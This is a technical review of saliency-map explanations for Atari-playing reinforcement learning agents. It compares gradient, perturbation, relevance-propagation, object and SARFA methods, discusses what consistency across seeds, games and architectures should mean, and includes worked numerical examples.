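# How consistent are saliency explanations of game-playing agents across experiments, games and architectures?

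## Saliency maps of game-playing agents and what it means for them to be consistent

A saliency map is a picture that shows how strongly each part of an input affects a chosen output of a neural network. Researchers first drew these maps for image classifiers and later for game-playing agents, which are programs that choose actions in a game and learn from the reward that follows. Most of the work on agents uses games for the Atari 2600 console, such as Pong, Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man. The map is typically a coloured overlay on a game frame, bright on the ball or on a ghost, and people usually infer that the agent relies on whatever is bright. They often also assume that the map would look the same if someone ran the experiment again, retrained the agent or altered the game. Researchers have tested this assumption in several ways, and their results are hard to compare without knowing what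 each test changed and how that should have affected the map.

### How an Atari agent turns a screen into an action

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes the design that many later agents follow. The program shrinks each 210 by 160 pixel colour frame to an 84 by 84 greyscale image and stacks the last four frames, because a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving. The stack passes through two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image, and then a layer of 256 units. The final layer has one output for each legal action, between 4 and 18 depending on the game.

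Each output is a Q-value, the network's estimate of the total future reward if the agent takes that action now. Reward is the change in the game score, and later rewards count for less, by a factor γ per time step, so the total that the Q-value estimates is

$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

where T is the step at which the game ends. The program takes the action with the largest Q-value, apart from a share of random moves that keep it exploring. The rule that leads from what the agent sees to what it does is its policy.

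A deep Q-network (DQN) learns from reward, without labels showing which action was right. During training, the program samples past moves at random. For each move, it compares the Q-value of the chosen action with a target, which is the reward that followed plus γ times the highest Q-value on the next screen. It then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference. Reward therefore shapes the weights, which determine which parts of the screen affect the output.

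Other agents output action probabilities. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) studied agents of this type, called actor-critic agents, whose network has n + 1 outputs for a game with n actions. The first n become probabilities, and the last estimates the state value, which *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) defines as the expected return from a state if the agent keeps following its policy. One frame therefore yields two maps, one for the policy and one for the value, and Greydanus and colleagues found that they generally highlight very different regions. Their agents receive one frame at a time and carry earlier information in a memory layer, so a map of the current frame leaves out the memory's contribution.

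### The families of saliency map

Gradient saliency, also called Jacobian saliency, measures how fast an output changes with each pixel. It takes little computation and has an exact mathematical meaning. But Greydanus and colleagues explain that changing an image in the direction of the gradient tends to produce one that could never occur in the game, so the map may reflect sensitivity to unrealistic inputs.

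Perturbation saliency alters a patch of the image and records what happens to the output. Greydanus and colleagues blur a small region around a point (i, j) and compute

$$S(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \rVert^2$$

where I is the original sequence of frames, I′ is the same sequence with the latest frame blurred at that point, and π_u stands for the policy outputs just before the network converts them to probabilities. They repeat this at every fifth pixel. If the patch covers the ball in Pong, the blur makes the ball's position uncertain, and a large S means that the uncertainty matters to the policy.

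Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from an output score and works backwards. At each layer it divides a unit's relevance among the units below in proportion to their contributions, so the total stays the same down to the pixels. In an early application to Atari, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) traces the score of the dominant action back to all four stacked frames, with one relevance value per pixel per frame.

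Some networks produce their own saliency maps. *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues, 2019) adds an attention module to a standard Atari network. The module learns during training how much weight to give each part of the image, and the agent scored about as well with it as without it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) points out that claims of built-in interpretability need the same tests as any others, so a map doesn't deserve more trust just because it comes from inside the network.

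Object saliency scores a whole object, usually by how much the Q-value changes when the method masks that object with the background. A related approach adds up a pixel map's saliency inside each object. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) does this over 50 labelled frames to obtain an attention profile, the share of saliency that falls on each named object. "Attention" here means a sum of saliency values and implies nothing about human attention.

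### Why agents are harder to explain than image classifiers

An image classifier maps one picture to one label, but an agent's action may be rewarded much later, after a delay that Mnih and colleagues say can be thousands of time steps. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) add in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that people try to explain more with a saliency map of an agent than with one of a classifier. They usually use a classifier's map to see which pixels mattered for a label. With an agent, they use maps of single frames to argue about strategies that unfold over many frames, such as digging a tunnel through the wall in Breakout, although no single output of the network corresponds to digging a tunnel.

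An agent's actions affect which frames it sees. If it rates moving left highest, it will mostly see the left side of the game. Two agents can therefore see different frames, and if each saliency map comes from its own agent's play, differences between the maps can reflect the frames as well as the networks. Beylier and colleagues avoid this by scoring every agent on one fixed set of frames.

There is no labelled right answer for what should be salient. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, argue that nobody can confirm a heatmap of any deep network, because the network's true reason for its output is unknown, and that the problem is worse for agents. One substitute used for image classifiers is overlap with a box drawn around the object. For Atari agents, researchers have used data on where human players look. Maier and colleagues rebuild the console as a program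 through which gradients can flow, identical to a reference emulator on 64 games. Attributions for the console can then be compared with a known mechanism, but a trained agent playing on it is still as opaque as before.

### Six things that "consistent" can mean

The word "consistency" has no settled meaning. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of 361 papers on explainable AI, uses it only to mean that identical inputs receive identical explanations, and uses "continuity" to mean that similar inputs receive similar explanations. For game-playing agents, a broader definition is more useful, in which consistency is agreement between saliency results when one stated factor changes. Six such factors appear in the literature.

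The narrowest comparison is between repeated runs of one agent, where the weights stay fixed and only the play differs. Atrey and colleagues surveyed published claims based on saliency maps and found that few came with any test. The researchers behind one claim did make this comparison, collecting further maps from several runs of the game.

A comparison across seeds also repeats the training. A seed is the random starting point of a training run, and two seeds give two different agents from the same training setup. Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with each algorithm, so they can test whether agents trained with the same algorithm resemble each other more than they resemble agents trained with another.

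Experiments can vary the training algorithm, which is how the network learns, or the architecture, which is how its layers are arranged. Beylier and colleagues compared four training algorithms on identical network architectures: DQN, its variant QR-DQN, and two actor-critic methods, A2C and PPO. For architecture, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* tracked the relevance that DQN agents placed on objects in Breakout during training and related the emergence of their strategy to the depth of the network.

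A game variant alters one element of a game. Atrey and colleagues shifted the wall of bricks in Breakout and the tunnel through it sideways, then recomputed the saliency maps for the same agent. Other studies retrain agents on each variant. Beylier and colleagues did this with three versions of Pong that differed in which balls were present and which earned reward. Only using the same agent throughout isolates the effect of the screen, because retraining also changes the network.

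Different games share few objects, so their saliency maps cannot match directly, but the same pattern can recur across games. In Breakout, Beylier and colleagues saw saliency move early in training from the bricks and the on-screen score to the ball and the paddle, before the agents' scores improved much. They report the same early dynamics in Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man.

Finally, a study can change the saliency method while keeping the agent and frames fixed. Beylier and colleagues used LRP for their main results and repeated the key ones with plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and perturbation. Different methods do not necessarily agree. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) applied four methods to a single diabetes prediction by one network.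 Plain gradients ranked a family-history score as the most important input, while SHAP, another common method, ranked glucose first.

### When a map should stay the same and when it should change

In all six comparisons, a saliency map should be judged by whether it follows the agent's reasoning, meaning the computation that leads from the screen to the output and the parts of the screen it uses. Agreement between maps is therefore not always good, nor is disagreement always bad. For example, a method that only traced the outlines of objects would give nearly the same map for every seed and every algorithm, but would reveal nothing about any of the agents.

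| | Map stays the same | Map changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning stays the same | Correct | False alarm |
| Reasoning changes | Missed change | Correct |

*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a measurement. It compared pairs of models with the same architecture, some trained from different seeds and some with random weights. For each pair, it measured the distance between the models' internal activations on a given text and the distance between their saliency scores. A good saliency method should show a high rank correlation between the two distances. This approach assumes that activations are a fair stand-in for reasoning.

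A simpler proxy for how models reason is their behaviour, on the assumption that two models reason alike if they give the same answers. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the literature relies on this assumption, which implies that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions. Atanasova and colleagues reject the assumption because similar predictions can come from different reasoning. Rawal and colleagues go further and want explanations to show those differences in reasoning.

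An experiment on Atari agents supports critics of the behavioural rule that agents making the same decisions should have the same saliency maps. Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame that encoded the move an expert agent would most probably make, and trained agents to predict the expert's policy. Control agents received random values in the same pixels. All the agents reached average scores at or above human baselines, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. Their perturbation maps differed clearly in all three games tested. The behavioural rule would count that difference against the maps, but the maps were right to differ because the researchers had given only one group useful hints. The rule holds only if "the same decisions" means the same decisions on every possible screen, including screens with false hints, which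 never occur in ordinary play.

So whether saliency maps should agree depends on what is being compared. Two saliency methods applied to the same network and frame explain the same reasoning, so if they disagree, it is because they measure different things. Atanasova and colleagues expect explanations to differ between architectures. It is less clear what to expect from networks that differ only in their seed, because two training runs may not end in the same strategy. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026), which studies text classifiers, partly addresses this problem. From 200 models that differ only in their seed, it keeps those whose accuracy does not differ significantly, and it compares their LRP explanations only on texts that they all label the same way. This removes differences that show up in performance, but the remaining models may still reach the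 same label through different reasoning.

Researchers need to state what they expect before a test, because almost any outcome can look reasonable afterwards. If the map changes when the wall in Breakout moves, people can call the method sensitive or noisy depending on whether they like it. Atrey and colleagues therefore write each claim in a fixed form: a set of concepts is salient, which implies that the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. For Breakout, the claim was that salient bricks mean the agent identifies a partly finished tunnel and steers the ball towards it. If that is true, saliency on the tunnel should barely change when the whole wall shifts. Instead, it weakened when the wall moved left and grew when it moved right, which counts against the claim.

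### Faithfulness and human intuition

Consistency is about how maps relate to each other, whereas faithfulness is the degree to which a map reflects what the network uses. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and they consider it dangerous to conflate the two. In their example, a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend, and a judge mistakes a plausible but unfaithful explanation of that prediction for the model's real reasoning.

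In a game, saliency maps can easily have some of these three properties without the others. Maps that highlight the ball in Breakout for every seed would be consistent and look sensible, but they would be wrong if the agents mainly used something else. The hint-pixel maps were informative even though they look strange to anyone who knows the game. Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness because people who could tell whether a map was faithful would already understand the network and would not need the map. Nikulin and colleagues score their attention maps against a dataset of human gameplay, which measures resemblance to people, but an agent may play well by other means.

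Tests of faithfulness usually intervene on the input. Atanasova and colleagues hide the most salient words of a text in steps of ten per cent and record how quickly the model's performance falls. They score overlap with human annotations separately. Such tests are still indirect, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because the available measures rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary between tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will be faithful everywhere and suggest asking instead how faithful it is for a given model, task or range of inputs. For Atari agents, this means a saliency map may be faithful for one game or kind of frame but not another.

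## How object saliency is computed and which choices change the map

Li, Sycara and Iyer (2017) introduced object saliency in *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* because they found pixel maps hard to read. In their example from Ms. Pac-Man, where the player moves through a maze eating pellets and avoiding ghosts, the agent moves right. The gradient map highlights a vague region, and they could not tell from it which objects the agent relied on or why it went right. A map of whole objects is easier to read, but computing one requires deciding what counts as an object, what to paint in its place and in which order to subtract. Those decisions alone can make two maps of the same agent on the same frame look different.

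### Masking one object at a time

The program first has to find the objects. Li and colleagues made a small picture, called a template, by hand for each type of object. The program slides each template across the frame and computes its correlation with the patch of screen beneath it at each position. A high correlation counts as a match. Freeway needed templates for two types of object, and Ms. Pac-Man needed them for six.

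The program then paints over one matched object with the background colour. This turns the original state s into a new state s_o, in which the object seems to be missing. It runs the network on both and subtracts:

$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$$

Here a is the action with the highest Q-value on the original screen. It stays fixed, even if the agent would choose a different action on the masked screen. A positive w means that the Q-value falls when the object disappears, and Li and colleagues call such an object "good" because the agent expects reward from it. A negative w marks a "bad" object, whose removal raises the Q-value. The program scores every object this way and shades it by its score. Li and colleagues count 2k runs of the network for k objects, although k + 1 are enough if the program stores the result for the original screen.

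*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (Iyer, Li and colleagues, 2018) uses the same steps and formula. The labels "good" and "bad" suit pellets and ghosts, but they make less sense for Pac-Man himself. Hiding him will raise or lower the Q-value, but the sign of that change is little evidence of whether he brings reward.

Both descriptions leave some details of the masking open. The network receives the last four frames, but the program looks for objects only in the most recent one. Masking a ghost only in that frame makes it seem to have just vanished, while masking it in all four removes it from the whole sequence. Some of the agents receive extra input channels, one for each type of object, that mark where those objects are. For these agents, painting over an object in the picture removes it from the input only if the program also clears it from the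 extra channels.

### Graph segmentation and the reversed sign

Sundar (2018), in *Transparency in Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, a master's thesis from the same group at Carnegie Mellon University, replaced the templates with graph segmentation. This method treats each pixel as a point, links it to its eight neighbours and gives each link a weight equal to the difference in intensity. Every pixel starts as its own region. The program merges two neighbouring regions C₁ and C₂ if the weight of the link between them is below

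$$\min\left(\mathrm{Int}(C_1)+\frac{k}{|C_1|},\;\mathrm{Int}(C_2)+\frac{k}{|C_2|}\right)$$

where |C| is the number of pixels in a region and Int(C) is the largest weight in its minimum spanning tree, the lightest set of links that holds the region together. The constant k, which Sundar set to 300, controls how readily regions merge. It matters most for small regions, because the program divides it by their size. Finally, the program merges away any region of fewer than five pixels, so a very small object cannot have a score of its own.

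Sundar first describes removing an object by inpainting, which works inwards from the object's edge and replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the known pixels around it. The definition of saliency that follows instead uses masking with the background colour. The two methods should look almost the same on a plain background, but if Pac-Man is touching a wall, inpainting can spread the wall's colour into the gap.

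The larger difference is in the subtraction. Sundar defines

$$w = Q(s_o,a) - Q(s,a)$$

which is the earlier score multiplied by −1. Sundar explains that lighter objects in the map do not support the agent's action and darker ones do.

| | Li and colleagues; Iyer and colleagues | Sundar |
|---|---|---|
| Finding objects | Hand-made templates | Graph segmentation |
| Filling the gap | Background colour | Inpainting in one passage, background colour in the next |
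| Score | Q(s,a) − Q(s_o,a) | Q(s_o,a) − Q(s,a) |
| Object that raises the Q-value | Positive | Negative |

On a grey scale where larger numbers are lighter, a pellet that attracts the agent would be light under the first formula and dark under the second. The same shade can therefore mean opposite things in two works from the same group and year, both with Sundar as an author. Iyer and colleagues say that shading shows each object's importance, but they don't say which shade is positive. One of their examples suggests that dark marked objects that attract the agent in their maps too. Most people who saw that map expected Pac-Man to continue down towards some dark pellets, and he did. Sundar reprints the figure alongside the reversed formula. Either Iyer and colleagues drew positive scores dark, or their maps were made with Sundar's formula.

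The signs are inconsistent even within the thesis. Sundar also wrote a program that turns maps into sentences by adding up the scores of nearby objects in eight directions. As printed, it treats the direction with the highest total as the attractive one, then reports that the object there with the most negative score supports the action. Shades alone may not be comparable across sources, so anyone comparing maps should recompute the scores with one formula.

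### Which objects count, and on what scale

An object that is missing from the list gets no score, so on the map it can look the same as an object that has no influence. If the program finds a ghost in one frame and misses it in the next, the ghost's saliency seems to disappear even though the agent has not changed. Li and colleagues tested their templates on 100 labelled frames from each of five games and had no false matches, but the templates found only 88 per cent of the objects in River Raid and 92 per cent in Ms. Pac-Man.

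Leaving out the background is also a choice. Sundar defends it with an experiment on adversarial noise, small pixel changes calculated to alter the agent's action. As the permitted size of the changes shrank, the noise in Freeway and Space Invaders fell only on objects. But when Beylier and colleagues summed pixel saliency over objects in their versions of Pong, three of their four methods placed more than 60 per cent of it on the background. Some of that background saliency may be noise in the methods, but an object map leaves it out whether or not it is noise.

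How objects are grouped affects the map as much as which objects are listed. The segmentation software in *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the whole brick wall in Breakout as one object. A map based on that segmentation could show that the wall matters, but not whether the agent responds to a gap in it. Splitting objects too finely can hide their importance, because similar objects can substitute for each other. Suppose a Q-value is 5 when at least one of two pellets is visible and 4 when neither is. Masking one pellet at a time gives w = 0 for both, while masking them together gives w = 1.

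Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by averaging an object's effect over all combinations of the other objects. In the invented case, each pellet would receive 0.5. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies Shapley values to agents through a method called SVERL. The values must add up to the difference between knowing every feature and knowing none, so two interchangeable pellets still receive the credit they share. The drawback is that the number of combinations doubles with each added object.

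Drawing the map also requires a scale for the scores. *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2022) describes a Pac-Man agent whose Q-values were around 1 in some states and around 50 in others. A w of 0.5 would be half of the Q-value in the first case and one per cent of it in the second. If the program stretches each frame's scores to fill the range from black to white, an object with that score may appear white in both states.

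Stretching can also change the shade of an object whose score stays the same. For example, if a frame has scores of −1.0, 0 and +0.3, the object with a score of 0 gets a shade of 0.77 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so it looks fairly bright even though it has no influence. If the object with a score of −1.0 then leaves the screen, 0 becomes the lowest score and that object turns black. A fixed scale with zero in the middle avoids this, but it produces faint maps for frames where every score is small.

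### Masked frames the agent never met in training

The formula assumes that Q(s_o,a) is what the agent would estimate if the object were absent. This is more plausible for objects that can disappear during play. When Pac-Man eats a pellet, the game replaces it with background, so a frame with one pellet masked looks much like frames from training. Pong always has its paddles, so masking one creates a screen that can't occur in the game. In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) list such impossible screens among the limitations of their own masking method, SARFA, and they never remove a king in their chess experiments.

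Atrey and colleagues have a more general objection to masks. A real change in a game alters the underlying state, such as an enemy's position, and the game then draws a new picture, whereas a mask alters only the picture. They argue that the network's output for such a picture may not be well defined. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of attribution methods, describes the same problem as extrapolation, because the model never trained on such inputs and its output for them depends on what it learned from other data. Part of w may therefore be a reaction to an odd picture, which the formula cannot separate from the effect of losing the object. Masking an empty patch doesn't work as a control, because painting background over background leaves the picture unchanged.

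Masking can cause large distortions. Huber and colleagues found that their agents sometimes gave a fully masked frame a higher value than the original, which is hard to explain by the absence of objects. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) reports that hiding unimportant parts of a medical scan pushed a classifier towards "healthy" even though the tumour was still visible. The colour of the mask also matters. Black resembles the background in most Atari games, so a black mask roughly deletes an object, whereas a grey mask adds a new shape. Huber and colleagues conclude that a map made by masking shows only how sensitive the agent is to that particular kind of mask.

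One remedy is to fill the gap with a second model that generates realistic pictures, although *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that someone then has to check the second model. Another is to include masked inputs in training. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) train a language model on text with words hidden, so that inputs with missing parts are familiar to it. A game-playing agent could train on masked screens in the same way, but the resulting map would explain the retrained agent, not the original one.

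### Good states and good actions

Even with realistic masks, w combines two quantities. A Q-value depends both on how good the situation is and on how good the action is compared with the alternatives. Huber and colleagues separate the two by subtracting the average Q-value over all actions:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a'} Q(s,a')$$

where |𝒜| is the number of actions. The result estimates the advantage of an action, meaning how much better it is than the average one. An object can change the average a great deal and leave every advantage alone. Its w will be large, yet the agent would do the same thing without it.

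Puri and colleagues illustrate this with a chess position in which the engine Stockfish plays a bishop move that traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it changes the value of every move White could make, including the bishop move, so w marks the queen as salient. Methods that compare the whole set of outputs can make a different mistake. Removing a certain black pawn makes another bishop move more attractive without affecting the value of the move Stockfish chose. Greydanus and colleagues' perturbation saliency then highlights the pawn, which Puri and colleagues consider irrelevant to the chosen move.

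SARFA, short for Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution, tries to exclude both. It first converts Q-values into shares that add up to 1, using the softmax function:

$$P(s,a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s_o,\hat a)$$

where â is the action that the agent chose. If masking an object adds the same amount to every Q-value, the top and bottom of the fraction grow by the same factor, so P does not change and Δp is zero. This removes the effect of the state's overall value.

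Next, SARFA leaves out â and computes the shares of the remaining actions before and after masking. The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the masked shares have moved from the original ones, and it is zero if they are identical. SARFA turns it into a similarity and combines the two parts:

$$K = \frac{1}{1+\mathrm{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

S is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, so it is low if either is low. An object scores highly when masking it makes the chosen action less attractive (high Δp) but barely changes the balance among the other actions (high K). Puri and colleagues removed pieces in chess and blurred patches in Atari games, but the formulas can be used with any mask.

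### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. An agent playing Ms. Pac-Man can go LEFT, RIGHT or UP, and it chooses LEFT. The program masks a ghost, restores it, and then masks a pellet.

| Masked object | Q(LEFT) | Q(RIGHT) | Q(UP) | Choice | w | Δp | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.0 | LEFT | | | |
| Ghost | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.0 | LEFT | −1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pellet | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.0 | RIGHT | +0.3 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

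Removing the ghost raises the value of every action by 1.0. Li and colleagues' formula gives w = 5.0 − 6.0 = −1.0, which makes the ghost the strongest object on the map. The softmax probability of LEFT stays at 0.457, so Δp and S are zero.

Masking the pellet lowers LEFT by only 0.3, but that puts RIGHT ahead. LEFT's share falls from 0.457 to 0.368, so Δp is about 0.09. Between the other two actions, RIGHT's share rises slightly, from 0.690 to 0.711, which gives a KL of about 0.001 and a K of about 0.999. S is therefore about 0.16. The ghost looks most important on the w map but has no effect on the choice, which is decided by the minor-looking pellet. The advantage formula gives the same result, since the ghost's whole −1.0 belongs to the state, while about 0.23 of the pellet's 0.3 belongs to the action.

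The ghost does lower the agent's estimate of its future reward, so w is the right measure for explaining why the agent rates its position poorly, but not for explaining why it went left. Huber and colleagues saw this difference in practice. Most of the methods they tested often highlighted the on-screen score in Pac-Man, which is a good clue to the value of a state but unnecessary for choosing a move. None of the SARFA maps they looked at did so.

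A second invented ghost, above Pac-Man, shows one of SARFA's weaknesses. Suppose masking it raises the value of UP from 4.0 to 6.0 and leaves the other two actions unchanged. The agent would now go UP, but w is zero because the value of LEFT has not changed. SARFA gives Δp of about 0.24, K of about 0.69 and S of about 0.35, more than twice the pellet's score. Puri and colleagues designed K to lower the scores of objects like this one, which affect actions other than the chosen one. Here K lowers the score only mildly, and it is not obvious that it should lower it more. The agent goes left partly because this ghost makes going up a bad idea, and most people would count that as a reason.

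The scale of the rewards also affects the result. If every Q-value in the table were ten times larger, the agent would make the same choices, but the pellet's Δp would rise from 0.09 to about 0.76 and its S from 0.16 to about 0.86. Li and colleagues divided rewards by the largest one in the game, while Huber and colleagues scaled them so that the smallest possible reward was 1. SARFA scores from two agents are therefore comparable only if their Q-values are on the same scale. The formula also has no clear meaning for an object that counts against the chosen action, because Δp is then negative and S falls outside the range from 0 to 1.

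SVERL computes separate Shapley values for the probability of an action and for the expected return, so an object can have a large score in one and none in the other. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) proves that a feature's contributions to an action's probability average to zero over the states an agent visits in the long run, because the positive and negative contributions cancel. A study that averages these scores over ordinary play would therefore find that no object matters to any agent, unless it takes their absolute values first.

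## Comparing maps by eye across games and agents

The simplest way to compare saliency maps from two agents is to put a few side by side and explain any differences. Sundar's thesis compares two agents this way and offers the result as a reason to prefer object maps to pixel maps. Other researchers made similar comparisons with other kinds of map, but few tested their explanations.

### The case for object maps

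Sundar applied four methods to one frame of Ms. Pac-Man and one trained DQN: plain gradients, guided backpropagation (which discards negative gradients during the backward pass), Grad-CAM and an optimised mask. The four maps suggested very different reasons for the agent's move. She argues that plain gradients describe the network only for inputs very close to the current frame. Grad-CAM, which weights the features in the last convolutional layer by their gradients, suits classifiers, but she doubts that it suits agents, because an agent may choose UP on many very different screens. Masks require a sensible choice of what to alter, and she considers whole objects the natural choice. Object saliency is a fifth method that gives its own answer, so the disagreement among the other four doesn't show that it is right.

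Her case also relies on adversarial noise, which she made with the fast gradient sign method:

$$x^* = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$$

Here x is the frame, J is a loss that rises as the network moves away from its original action, and ε sets the size of the added noise. In Freeway, noise too faint for a person to see changed the agent's action from UP to DOWN. Sundar compared the maps with and without noise for one frame of Freeway and one of Space Invaders. The object maps differed plainly. The pixel maps differed too, but she thought a person could not detect the noise from them. She concluded that an unaided person or a simple classifier could learn to detect noise from object maps.

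She did not train such a classifier or test whether people could do it. Detection is also harder than her comparison suggests, because a detector would have no clean frame to compare with. It would instead need an estimate of how much object maps vary in ordinary play. They can vary a lot, because each map explains the Q-value of the action the agent currently prefers. If noise changes that action from UP to DOWN, the map explains a different output, but this also happens when the agent changes direction for a good reason. Two pairs of frames are too few to show that noisy maps fall outside the normal range.

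The formula also fits poorly with Sundar's observation that the noise fell only on objects as ε shrank. It changes every pixel with a nonzero gradient by the same amount, so a smaller ε should make the noise fainter everywhere without confining it to objects. She also lists the option of limiting the total change across the frame, which would concentrate the noise where the gradients are largest. If she used that option, the noise fell on roughly the same pixels that a gradient map would highlight, and her evidence that objects matter comes from the same gradients whose maps she finds hard to interpret.

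### Rainbow and the Value Prediction Network

To compare architectures, Sundar drew object maps and pixel maps for two agents that play Ms. Pac-Man, Rainbow and the Value Prediction Network (VPN), using three frames per agent. Rainbow is a DQN with several improvements, such as replaying the most informative moves more often and predicting a distribution of future rewards instead of only their average. The VPN learns a simplified model of the game and uses it to plan a set number of steps ahead. Rainbow's average score was almost double the VPN's.

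She inferred from the object maps that Rainbow predicts high reward from pellets close to Pac-Man and along his path, while everything further away has equal influence. For the VPN, pellets in the direction of the move counted in its favour and pellets in the opposite direction counted against it, as she expected, but distant objects also affected the decision. She could draw no useful conclusion from the pixel maps about why one agent outperformed the other.

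Her description may be accurate for those six maps, but it is weak evidence about the two architectures. The agents differ in their networks, training and skill, and any of these could explain the difference between their maps. The VPN agent may respond to distant pellets because it plans ahead. It may instead do so because it plays less well, in which case a half-trained Rainbow agent might do the same. Sundar does not say whether both agents received the same three frames, so some of the difference may come from the screens.

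The comparison also includes only one agent of each kind, so it can't show how much two Rainbow agents with different seeds would differ. With so few agents, even success in a blind test would be weak evidence. If someone predicted that distant objects matter more to VPN agents and used this to identify the agents from unlabelled maps, a random guess would be right half the time. With three agents of each kind, there are 20 ways to choose which three are Rainbow, so a random guess would get all six right only 5 per cent of the time.

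The way the maps are drawn could even create the pattern she saw. In an invented example, two distant objects score −0.1 and +0.1 for both agents, while a nearby pellet scores 2.0 for one agent and 0.2 for the other. If the program stretches each map to run from 0 to 1, the distant objects get shades of 0 and 0.10 for the first agent, which look almost the same, but 0 and 0.67 for the second. A viewer would conclude that the distant objects influence the first agent about equally and the second unequally, although each object has the same score for both agents.

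### Other readings across architectures and games

Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, also compared two architectures on Ms. Pac-Man. In their attention agent, a memory network produces four queries, and each query produces a map of weights over the image. The agent receives only the weighted sums, which act as a bottleneck. The baseline is a deeper network with no bottleneck or memory. For both agents, the researchers drew perturbation maps of the policy and the value estimate, using a frame reached after more than 200 frames of play.

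The baseline and attention agents had similar policy maps, with saliency mostly around Pac-Man, though it was sharper in the attention agent. Their value maps were very different. The baseline's value estimate depended mainly on the on-screen score, while the attention agent's depended on paths further ahead through the maze. Someone comparing only the policy maps would have missed most of this difference.

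The cause is still uncertain. The attention agent played much better than the baseline, with a human-normalised score of 442.8 per cent against 195.9 per cent. It also has memory and receives its previous action and reward as extra inputs. The baseline lacks both, so it may depend more on the displayed score to judge how far the game has progressed. Mott and colleagues trained a second baseline with memory and the extra inputs but no attention, which could have helped to separate these explanations. However, it reached only 6.4 per cent on Ms. Pac-Man, and their saliency comparison uses only the baseline without memory.

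The two Ms. Pac-Man studies also suggest opposite relationships between skill and how widely saliency spreads. In Sundar's comparison, the better player's map highlights nearby pellets, while distant objects affect the weaker player. In Mott and colleagues' comparison, the better player's value estimate depends on places further away. Either pattern is easy to explain after the fact, since a good player might ignore distractions or look ahead. The methods differ, so the findings don't contradict each other, but neither supports a general link between skill and the spread of saliency.

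Atrey and colleagues quote a third comparison, of two agents that drive a racing car, from Douwe van der Wal's 2018 thesis, *Advantage Actor-Critic Methods for CarRacing*. One agent's policy saliency was weak on the road and almost absent on the engine indicator, and the other showed the opposite. Van der Wal suggests that this is because the first agent was trained on continuous controls. Braking at 0.3 instead of 0 affects the car greatly but is a small numerical change, perhaps too small for the network to learn from.

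The small number could also weaken the map even if the agent learned properly. Perturbation saliency is half the squared change in the output, so a change in braking from 0 to 0.3 gives 0.045. If the other agent's outputs are scores for separate actions, a change of 3 in one of them gives 4.5, a hundred times as much. Its map would look much stronger even if the road mattered equally to both agents. Dividing each agent's saliency by the normal variation in its outputs would be a simple first check.

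Comparisons across games depend even more on the viewer's judgment, because the objects differ. Mott and colleagues describe a "trip wire" in both Space Invaders and Breakout, a place where the agent reacts when something crosses it. In Space Invaders, two spots of attention follow the ship, one on each side, and the ship dodges when a bullet crosses one. In Breakout, attention spreads around the ball at first, then narrows to a line, and the paddle moves once the ball crosses it. The maps look different, so the claim that the strategy recurs depends on the researchers' interpretation of what the attention is for. One could test that interpretation by checking whether the agent reacts more reliably to objects crossing the marked place than to objects crossing other places equally far from the player.

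### A survey of 46 claims

To find out how often researchers interpreted saliency maps without testing their interpretations, Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers that cited the original work on four types of saliency map. They found 46 claims about agents in 11 of the papers. All 46 treated salient areas as a sign of what the agent focused on. Forty also proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and three came with additional experimental evidence.

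| Type of saliency | Claims | Proposed an explanation | Had further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (Jacobian) | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Perturbation | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Object | 5 | 4 | 2 |
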